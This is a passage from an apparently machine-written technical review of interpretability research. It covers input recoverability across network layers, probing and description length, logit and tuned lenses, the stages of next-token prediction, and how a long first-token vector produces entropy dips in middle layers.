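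### Recoverability in image networks

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (October 2026) applied a usable-information measure to image-recognition networks. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder could reconstruct. Xu and colleagues show that R² is a form of usable information under suitable restrictions on the decoder.

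Excluding layers that process one pixel at a time, the first layer scored close to 1.0 in seven of the nine networks, while the last scored 0.1 to 0.4. Each score compares a layer with its own input, so a low score in the last layer means that this layer loses much of what it receives. It does not mean that little of the original image has survived to that point.

The best predictor of a layer's score was the number of directions its input varied in, relative to the layer's number of outputs. Training had no consistent effect. In 10 of 13 networks, including some trained on smaller image collections, the trained layers scored slightly lower on average than layers with random weights, and in the other three they scored slightly higher. This suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the loss in these networks. These results are only indirect evidence about transformers, where the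 running sum carries a layer's input forward along with its output.

The researchers also checked whether such a score reliably reflects the true amount of information. They used black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels. There are only 512 of these, so they could calculate the information directly. As with language models, the output identified the input perfectly, which they note happens when the set of inputs is finite and there is no noise. They therefore had to add noise to see any difference between networks.

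With noise, the scores of the best possible decoder ranked the networks almost exactly by how much information they retained, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For a linear decoder, the correlation was 0.85. When one network in a pair was random and the other was trained to classify images, the linear decoder gave the higher score to the network that retained more information in only 67.8% of pairs, compared with 90.1% for the best possible decoder. Linear probes may be similarly unreliable for deciding whether a trained language model retains less of its input than a random one.

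### The debate over what probes show

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raised the problem of exact information before Nikolaou and colleagues published their proof. It argued that the natural aim of probing is to estimate mutual information. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can build, simple or not, because a weaker one gives a worse estimate.

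BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, since the network adds no information to its input and, under the assumptions of the argument, loses none. A perfect probe would therefore do just as well on the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) has the same aim but recommends choosing probes by comparing them with a randomised control, rather than by their loss on the real task alone. Li and Subramani's random labels are one such control. But a control does not explain why it matters which layer a simple probe succeeds in.

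Voita and Titov, who had both worked on the 2019 study, proposed a measure that does. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines it as the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the vectors. One way to calculate this is to train a probe in stages. The probe predicts the first few labels, trains on the correct answers, predicts the next few, and so on. Poor predictions make the message longer.

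Suppose the labels are 1,000 occurrences of our four verbs, each equally likely. Sending them without the vectors takes 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits. If a probe guesses blindly for the first 50 occurrences and then makes no more mistakes, the message takes about 100 bits. If it needs 800 occurrences to learn the pattern, the message takes about 1,600. Description length captures this difference in effort, even though both probes end up with perfect accuracy and the exact mutual information is 2 bits per verb in both cases.

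The same information can be harder to read from one network than from another. For example, Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech probes needed far more labelled examples on a random network than on a trained one. Exact mutual information is equal for the two networks, but a measure that includes the effort of reading the information is not.

By the same reasoning, a network can be said to forget a word in a weaker sense when it makes the word measurably harder to read, even if an unlimited reader could still recover it. Forgetting in this sense depends on the reader, so a result such as "the word fades after layer 6" is incomplete unless it specifies which reader was used and how many examples it had.

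### Finite precision

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which adds a kind of noise to every vector. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 (about 0.004) apart. Both 0.500 and 0.501 become 0.5 in this format, so a network that distinguished two inputs only by this number would lose the distinction completely. Two whole vectors are much less likely to become identical, because thousands of entries would have to match at once.

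Von Strauss tested this by rounding the vectors of Llama and Qwen models after the network had computed them. He found no collisions among up to 100,000 prompts in bfloat16, and none after rounding each entry to 8 bits. With 4 bits, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mainly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and not the vectors.)

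A simple calculation explains where collisions can start. Let m be the smallest distance between any two vectors, d the number of entries in each, and δ the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can't meet if each moves by less than m/2, so there can be no collisions as long as

δ < m/√d

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per vector, so the gap has to be smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance. The 4-bit rounding broke this condition in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. Von Strauss used the largest entry in each layer to set the gap, so a few extreme values may have made the rounding coarser than necessary.

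For very long prompts, collisions must exist even at 16 bits. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are more possible prompts of this length than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings, so the calculation reveals little about ordinary text. But it does show that the theorem, which describes an ideal network, can't hold for every prompt on a real computer.

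### Whether later layers can use what a probe cannot

For the hypothesis of Voita and colleagues, it matters most whether the rest of the network can read the information about the input. The next layer differs from a probe because it receives the vector at full machine precision, can apply non-linear functions to it and can magnify small differences, as in the example of multiplying by 1,000. Training has also adapted the layer to the exact way the layers below encode information, whereas a probe has to learn this encoding from a limited number of examples.

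Some evidence suggests that later layers make hidden details readable again. Rizwan and colleagues found that token identity partly recovers in the later layers of Llama and Gemma, and this recovery must come mostly from information that the middle layers still held. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the network can no longer access the token, although the recovery doesn't prove that the network used the token for its predictions.

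SIPIT can test thousands of candidate words by running the model on each one. The network's remaining layers each run only once and can't do such a search, so they may be unable to recover some details that SIPIT can.

Only the prediction head uses the output of a next-token model's top layer. In the test with the quick brown fox, two different passages might lead to probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9802 for "dog". With enough precision and computing time, that difference could help identify the passage, but it would almost never change the word the model produces.

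## How the prediction forms in later layers

The prediction head normally receives only the top layer's vectors, but researchers can also apply it to a lower layer's vectors to get the prediction the network would make if it skipped the layers in between. Comparing these predictions across layers tests the second claim of the hypothesis, that information about the output builds up towards the top layer. Voita and colleagues saw this information rise in small models. Later tools show which words a much larger model favours at each layer.

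### Reading a prediction from a lower layer

The simplest of these tools is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. (A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) Let h be a token's vector at some layer, and let W be the output matrix, which turns a vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer adds its update to the running sum, so the model's final scores are

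Norm(h + updates from all later layers) · W

where Norm rescales the vector. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · W

In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the method unreliable in other models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token itself.

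The logit lens also favours some tokens systematically. Suppose the only candidates after "my dog is" are "the", "hairy" and "asleep", and a middle layer's vector gives them scores of 2, 1 and 1. The lens then gives "the" a probability of 58%. If the later layers lower the score of "the" by 3 in every sentence, its final probability is only 6%. This change looks like a response to the particular sentence, although the later layers make the same correction everywhere. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

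Belrose and colleagues therefore developed the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The vector b can supply constant corrections like the one for "the". The matrix A helps when a lower layer stores a prediction along different directions from those the output matrix reads. The researchers keep the model frozen and train A and b to reproduce its final prediction. Because the lens is not trained on the actual next token, the training objective does not reward it for learning facts about text that the model lacks.

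The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted better in models of up to 20 billion parameters. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that influenced the lens most, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately.

But a trained correction can also make a prediction appear too early. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer with no layers can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack". Such a model consists of an embedding and an output matrix, and a tuned lens on the starting vector has almost the same form, so it can produce "Obama" before any layer has run. A correct prediction in the lowest layers may therefore show only that the input token is still readable. The logit lens tends instead to miss predictions that are already present in another form.

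### Common words appear first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to record the top guess at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The inputs were Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the final layer. First-layer guesses outside the 1,000 most common tokens almost always changed.

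Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that the early layers lack context and so predict the most common words. However, the lens would also predict a common word if a layer's vectors contained no information. The best it could do then would be to give the model's average prediction every time, so its top token would always be the same. The lens is trained to predict well from layer 1, whereas ordinary training scores only the model's final output and so does not directly reward a good prediction at that layer.

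The researchers checked whether frequent tokens had skewed the lens. They trained lenses that learned from the most common token 1,000 times less often, and that token still dominated the early guesses. They conclude that the guesses reflect how much information the early vectors contain. That is a safer reading than that the network first predicts "the" and then revises that prediction.

They also recorded the first layer at which the model's final output became the lens's top prediction. The table gives rough averages for two models with 32 layers each. For the factual questions, it includes only correct answers.

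| Token the model goes on to produce | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Near layer 20 | Near layer 20 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

The early figure for determiners is partly an artifact, because a lens that guesses "the" by default is right whenever the answer is "the". That default can't explain the results for factual answers. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer emerged at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, predicting "City" takes much less computation. The depth at which a prediction becomes readable therefore varies widely between tokens.

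### Deleting and swapping layers

A lens only reads the vectors, but Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) intervened on the network itself in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or ran two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. When the layers they changed were away from the two ends of the network, the models still gave their original top prediction 72% to 95% of the time, without retraining. Swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

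Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but not in GPT-2. The middle layers were more robust, so not every layer needs the finished output of the one below. Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are robust because the running sum gives the network many overlapping routes to the same output.

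From these and other measurements on models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The lowest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a word to its last one.
2. **Feature engineering.** The following layers work out what words mean in context. A linear probe that judged whether a word like "bank" had the same sense in two sentences did best in the middle layers. At that depth, the logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions.
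3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, the predictions become more certain, and "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, become more common. They are most frequent at about 85% of the network's depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons.

The first two stages resemble what Voita and colleagues called context encoding, and the last two correspond to the build-up of the prediction. An experiment by Lad and colleagues illustrates how the third stage might work. They used the activity of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. If many neurons contribute to a prediction, losing one layer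 matters less.

The researchers tested the last stage by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the upper half made the final predictions more certain, and repeating one at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen an existing prediction.

The evidence for when prediction begins is weaker. The researchers measured uncertainty with the logit lens and identified both kinds of neuron by multiplying their output weights by the output matrix. Both methods miss predictions that lower layers write in a form later layers must still convert to the model's output format. The midpoint is therefore better understood as the depth at which predictions become readable in that format.

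### What the upper half contributes

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a change at the same depth in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, using mostly ten school-level maths problems. Each layer's update, relative to the vector it was added to, shrank sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and grew again only in the last few layers.

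The direction of the updates changed too. An update that points the same way as the existing vector strengthens it, while one that points the opposite way partly erases it. After the first few layers, updates mostly erased until the middle of the network, then mostly strengthened in the upper half. This is some of the most direct evidence that a next-token model removes content before it refines its prediction. However, it doesn't identify what the model removes, and a layer that erases one thing while adding another would be hard to detect.

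Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the upper half hardly changed what the later layers added, yet it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. So the upper layers seem to make useful contributions that depend little on one another.

A second version of this experiment separated the two roles of a vector. The researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text, then measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the lower half of the network changed the computations at those later positions, but skipping one in the upper half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. By this measure, the upper half of the network is used almost entirely to predict each position's own next token.

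The logit lens gave a consistent result. Its predictions began to approach the final output at about the layer where the effect on later positions disappeared. The lens may place the start of prediction too late, but the skipping experiments don't depend on the lens.

The split also seems to scale with network size. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers rather than finish it early and use the remaining layers for something new.

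Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems, whether they compared levels of difficulty in maths or the number of steps in a factual question. Gupta and colleagues found that harder tokens take more layers, but they recorded when the final answer became readable, while Csordás and colleagues recorded which layers affected later computation. Both findings could be true if a model runs much the same sequence of operations on every problem but arrives at easy answers sooner.

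The training objective may partly explain why so many layers refine probabilities. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models on maths problems, some with the usual objective and some with one that covered only the answers. The models that didn't have to predict the questions used more of their layers to process the answers. The researchers suggest that trying to predict unpredictable questions takes up capacity. They examined just four examples this way, so the result is only suggestive.

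### Later tokens in a single vector

If a next-token model kept only what it needed to predict the next token, its vectors should contain little information about later tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this in GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the paper tested whether the vector at "in" already contains information about "York".

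They took this vector from one layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model was processing an unrelated prompt. They added "New" to the text and checked whether the model continued with "York". The prompt that worked best was a set of ten artificial vectors trained to draw out the information.

With a vector from layer 14, the model gave the same second token as in the original text more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, did so 20.1% of the time. This comparison matters because the test supplies "New", which already makes "York" likely. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

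Pal and colleagues used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, so their test probably favours predictable text. The success rate peaked in the middle layers, but its fall after that doesn't necessarily mean that the upper layers discard information about later tokens. An inserted vector can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it. Few layers remain above a vector inserted near the top, so its accuracy would fall even if it contained just as much information.

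Finding "York" in the vector also doesn't prove that the model prepared it for later use. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token because a later position will need it. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token happens to be useful later too. Recognising that the answer is New York City helps to predict "New", and it also puts "York" in the vector.

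Their experiments without credit for helping later positions suggest that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs, whereas the artificial number task led to clear pre-caching.

Models can learn this kind of preparation even when they are trained to predict only the next token. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, these models and models trained to predict several tokens at once had similar results on the task that required looking ahead.

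### Tracking the source of the text

A network might also need to track the process that generates its text. Suppose a source is in one of two states, which the earlier text reveals. In both states, the next token is A or B with equal probability. The token after that is always C in one state and always D in the other. The state does not affect the next prediction, so a vector used only for that prediction could drop it, but the network needs the state one step later to predict C or D.

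*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states, given the sequence so far. For a source called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in two dimensions. A linear map from the top-layer vectors closely reproduced this fractal.

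This shows that a network trained only on tokens can represent an ideal observer's beliefs about hidden states. It is weaker evidence that the vectors hold more than the next-token prediction. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, and the three token probabilities generally determine the belief state, so a vector that contained only the next-token prediction could show the same pattern. A source like the one with states leading to C or D would be a stricter test, because two different belief states lead to the same next-token prediction.

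### How much a next-token model can discard

Information that a later position needs must stay in some vector until that position attends to it. In the example with C and D, the vector just before A or B doesn't need to hold the state, because the later position could attend to the earlier text that reveals it. But if every vector had lost the state below the layer where that attention happens, the model could only guess between C and D. The relevant target in the lower layers is therefore the rest of the text, not just the next token.

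The results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that, in Llama 3.1 70B, later positions have mostly finished reading a token's vector by the middle of the network. After that, the vector could drop details that only those positions needed. But the ordinary training loss does not penalise keeping them, and the probe results suggest that many remain. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Subramani's linear probe for dictionary words was only slightly less accurate at the last layer than at the middle one. Its accuracy fell more over the first quarter of the layers, where later positions were presumably still reading the vectors.

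The early drop doesn't fit well with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a detail fades once it is no longer useful. It fits better with the idea that the network replaces a word's identity with something more useful for all the predictions that follow, such as the word's meaning in context. Another possible explanation is that the added context only makes the word harder to recover with a linear probe.

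### A similar pattern in an image model

Experiments on images check whether next-token training has similar effects outside language. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 to predict an image's pixels one after another, without labels or built-in knowledge that images are two-dimensional. A linear probe on its vectors still classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection with 96.3% accuracy.

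The probe worked best in the middle of the network, according to Bitshots' *image gpt*, a blog post about the model. The post explains this with the same two stages as Voita and colleagues, in which the network first builds a representation of the image and its last layers then predict the next pixel. The image's content helps with this prediction, but the output is only a pixel value, so the object need not be as easy to read from the top layer. Lad and colleagues' word-sense probe also peaked in the middle layers. In both cases, a decline in probe accuracy towards the top could reflect a change of format as well as a loss of information.

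### Successive or overlapping stages

The best evidence for successive stages comes from an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues moved vectors between two tasks. Pythia 6.9B answered multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D in one task and labelled film reviews as positive or negative in the other. The researchers took the vector at the answer position in the review task and inserted it at the same layer during the multiple-choice task.

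When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters, evidently because the remaining layers could use attention to recover the task from the rest of the prompt. When they did it in later layers, the model answered a multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". The switch happened at about the layer where, according to the tuned lens, the valid answers had moved to the top of the ranking. At the answer position, then, the model gathers context and chooses an answer in largely separate steps. But each prompt contained four worked examples and allowed only a few answers, so the separation may be cleaner than in ordinary text.

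Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions tended to improve with each successive layer, starting from the bottom of the network, which is evidence for overlap. A correction trained on one layer also usually worked nearly as well on nearby layers, so the vectors change their format gradually. The improvement in the lowest layers may come partly from the lens itself, which can learn what words tend to follow others.

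Averaging over tokens makes the stages look more gradual than they may be for any one token. If the prediction for "the" becomes readable at layer 5 and the prediction for a noun at layer 20, the average over both rises slowly even if each prediction appears abruptly. At layer 10, the network may already be refining its output at one position while still gathering context at another. Lad and colleagues also caution that several stages can occur within one layer and that individual tokens may take different paths.

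In next-token models, encoding and prediction overlap, but the balance shifts toward prediction in later layers. The lower half of the network gathers most of the context and supplies most of the information that later positions use, though some predictions can already be decoded there. The upper half mainly refines each position's own prediction. The six-layer next-token model of Voita and colleagues showed a similar overlap.

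## Whether a layer's geometric compression is forgetting

In many next-token models, a layer's vectors concentrate along a few directions in the middle of the network and spread out again in later layers. The main cause of this geometric compression is usually a single very long vector at the start of the text, which can make a whole layer look compressed even if the other vectors haven't changed. Geometric compression therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is discarding irrelevant details of its input, as it would under the information bottleneck.

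### Two measures of spread

To measure geometric compression, researchers stack a layer's vectors as the rows of a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The square of σ₁ is the vectors' total squared length along the direction where that total is largest. The square of σ₂ is the total along the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These squares add up to the total squared length of all the vectors, so each direction has a share

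pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The singular-value entropy is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

With the natural logarithm, H is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. H is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction. If r directions have equal shares, H is ln r, the highest possible value for r directions. This entropy describes only the shape of the cloud of vectors and does not measure how much information they carry about the input.

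Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle locates each point on it. But it extends equally in two directions, so its singular-value entropy is ln 2.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to compare a point's distances to different neighbours. If points lie evenly along a line, a point's 20th-nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as its 10th-nearest. In a plane it is about 1.41 times as far, and in ten dimensions only about 1.07 times. The GRIDE method finds the dimension that best fits these ratios across all points.

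The choice of vectors matters as much as the choice of measure. Prompt entropy is the singular-value entropy of all the token vectors in one text, so it depends on how much those vectors differ from each other. Dataset entropy compares many texts, using one average vector for each. The main studies of intrinsic dimension in language models also compare many texts but use only the last token's vector from each.

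### The dip in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text. Entropy fell steeply in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a next-token model, and then recovered, while in BERT-Base, a masked model, it stayed high and changed only mildly. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in the larger ones.

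Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast in image models. AIM predicts an image one patch after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its entropy also dipped in the middle layers, which were the best for classifying images. Four other image models, trained to recognise labelled objects, restore hidden patches or match different views of an image, did not follow this pattern. Their vectors became steadily more useful for classification towards the final layer. Skean and colleagues concluded that the training objective causes the dip, whatever the type of data, and they describe it as an information bottleneck.

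Skean and colleagues also tested each layer on 32 embedding tasks, such as sorting tweets by sentiment or grouping forum posts by topic, in which one vector represents each whole text. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the middle layers do well by discarding noise and keeping what matters.

However, a network can have good middle layers without a deep dip in entropy. Mamba, a next-token model that uses a running state in place of attention, has a much flatter entropy curve than Pythia. *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier paper by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), reports that using the best layer instead of the last raised a small Mamba model's average score on these tasks from 46.9% to 50.9%, and Pythia 410M's from 49.8% to 53.3%. The advantage of the middle layers is therefore at least as large in a kind of network that hardly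 compresses its vectors.

### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak at a depth where Skean and colleagues had found a dip. They studied five next-token models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last-token vectors from 10,000 20-token sequences.

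The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, far below 4,096. In four of the models it peaked between about layers 7 and 20, and in the fifth, OPT, between about layers 17 and 23. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low throughout the network, so the peak depends on meaningful structure in the text.

As the dimension rose, probes on the last-token vectors got worse at reading surface details such as how long a sentence was and which words it contained. They got better at detecting swapped neighbouring words, a word that didn't fit the sentence, and clauses in an implausible order. Accuracy on these tasks was near its highest by the end of the peak and mostly stayed there. Information about the words partly returned after the peak. The researchers suggest this was probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

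In these models, surface details become harder to read from the vectors while the vectors spread into more dimensions, so readable information about the input can fall without a fall in dimension. This makes sense if the network replaces a record of the words with a description of how they fit together, which can vary in more ways.

Models whose peak began in an earlier layer also tended to predict the next token better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the depth at which the peak began and the model's prediction loss was 0.65. Cheng and colleagues suggest that analysing the input sooner leaves a model more layers to refine its prediction.

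Other researchers have found different profiles. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues, who mainly studied image and protein models, linked meaning to a range of layers with low intrinsic dimension. The difference may arise because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sequence instead of taking the last one, and tested for meaning using nearest neighbours. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports an "hourglass" profile in six language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests a narrow middle.

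### The comparison with brain recordings

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) compared intrinsic dimension with brain recordings from three people who listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. For each layer of a model, they trained linear maps from the layer's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain, and measured how well these maps predicted the recordings.

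Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension generally predicted brain activity better. Across three sizes of OPT, the correlation was 0.85 after adjusting for vector size. The table shows, separately for each model, how well its layers predicted brain activity correlated with three measures of their dimension, averaged over points in the brain.

| Measure of dimension | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B | Pythia 6.9B |
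|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Directions needed to cover 99% of the variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The participation ratio is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. Like singular-value entropy, it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. In Pythia, the participation ratio was unrelated to the fit with the brain, although the other two measures were closely related to that fit. Whether a layer looks compressed can therefore depend on the measure, even when the vectors are the same.

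In OPT 1.3B, the fit peaked at layer 17, where the tuned lens's predictions of the next token began to improve sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Cheng and Antonello propose that a model first builds a rich description of the text, which raises the dimension, and then narrows it to a prediction. These findings support the idea of successive stages, but they are correlations in two families of models.

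Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) later found a peak at a slightly different depth in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*. They used written descriptions of photographs to predict the brain activity of people looking at them. In the two language models that predicted this activity best, the fit peaked just after the last range of layers with high intrinsic dimension.

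### One long vector causes the dip

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, explain why prompt entropy falls so steeply. In many next-token models, the vector for the first token, often a start-of-text marker, suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer within the first few layers. Researchers call its extreme entries massive activations. In six models tested on 7,500 maths problems, changes in this vector's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy.

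A theorem in the paper shows that the long vector forces the entropy down. Let x₀ be the first vector, M its squared length, and R the total squared length of the other vectors. Let θᵢ be the angle between x₀ and another vector xᵢ, and let

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

be the proportion of R that lies along the direction of x₀. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the largest total squared length along any direction. It must therefore be at least as large as the total along the direction of x₀, which is M from x₀ plus αR from the other vectors.

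Dividing by the overall total, M + R, gives a lower bound for the share of the largest direction:

p₁ ≥ p = (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

The entropy is highest if the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This gives

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

As the first vector gets longer, c grows, p approaches 1 and the upper limit on the entropy approaches 0.

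Suppose a text has eleven token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Each direction has a share of 1/11, and the entropy is ln 11, or 2.40 nats. Now stretch one vector to length 1,000. Its squared length is 1,000,000, while the other ten have a total of 10. The long vector's share is 0.99999, and each of the others has a share of about 0.000001. The entropy is

0.00001 + 10 × 0.000001 × 13.8 ≈ 0.00015 nats

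The long vector's own term is 0.00001, and 13.8 is the negative logarithm of each small share. The entropy is now close to zero, although the other ten vectors have the same lengths, directions and distances from each other as before. The entropy equals the theorem's upper limit for c = 100,000 and α = 0 because the remaining ten directions have equal shares.

The limit was also nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, where αR was small compared with M. The dip there came from the length of the first vector, and the other vectors lining up with it contributed little.

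To test the cause directly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran LLaMA3 8B without the update that the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the first token's vector. The vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. (The paper gives these values in bits but also describes such plots as normalised, so they may be fractions of the maximum.)

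In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long vector builds up through updates in several layers. Removing one of these updates weakened the dip, and removing all of them eliminated it. Gemma 7B produces the same imbalance by starting with a long first vector and shrinking the others, which it lengthens again in the late layers.

### What the dip reveals about lost input

In the example with eleven vectors, suppose each vector comes from a different word. Each vector then identifies its word, which provides log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, of information. After the stretch, the eleven vectors still differ, so they still provide 3.46 bits. A linear probe could also still identify every word, even though the singular-value entropy has fallen from 3.46 bits to about 0.0002.

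A network can also forget its input without a dip in entropy. Suppose a later layer rewrote the vectors so that the direction of each encoded only a prediction of the following word. If the eleven predictions were all different and their directions were at right angles, the entropy would be 2.40 nats, as at the start. But the vectors would no longer record the input words, except for what could be inferred from the predictions.

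In a next-token model, the long vector contains no information about the words that follow it, since the first position can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same marker, the vector is identical for every text. When the marker's vector accounts for nearly all of the squared length, the most dominant direction therefore contains almost no information about the context. This counts against the suggestion by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that the dominant directions in the compressed layers preserve high-level context and discard redundancy.

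The vectors the next layer reads may not be very compressed either. Most current transformers rescale each vector to a similar length before the attention and feed-forward steps read it. In the example, shrinking the long vector back to length 1 would restore the entropy to 2.40 nats. Measurements by Skean and colleagues fit this explanation. Entropy fell steeply only in the running sum, and fell mildly in the rescaled input to attention and in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. They interpreted this as the running sum filtering out noise, but one long vector in the sum would produce the same pattern.

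Dataset entropy, which uses each text's average vector, has the same problem. In a text of 100 tokens, the first vector might have length 1,000 while the other 99 have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Those 99 add up to a vector of length about 10, so the average points almost exactly along the first vector. If every text starts with the same marker, their averages all point in nearly the same direction, however different the texts are.

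The long first vector has much less influence on the intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues measured, because they used only the last vector of each sequence. Even if they had included it, one remote point among 10,000 would hardly affect GRIDE, which compares distances between neighbours. This explains how Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B can each have both a dip and a peak at similar depths. The first vector dominates the token vectors within a text, while the last vectors of different texts vary in more ways than in earlier layers.

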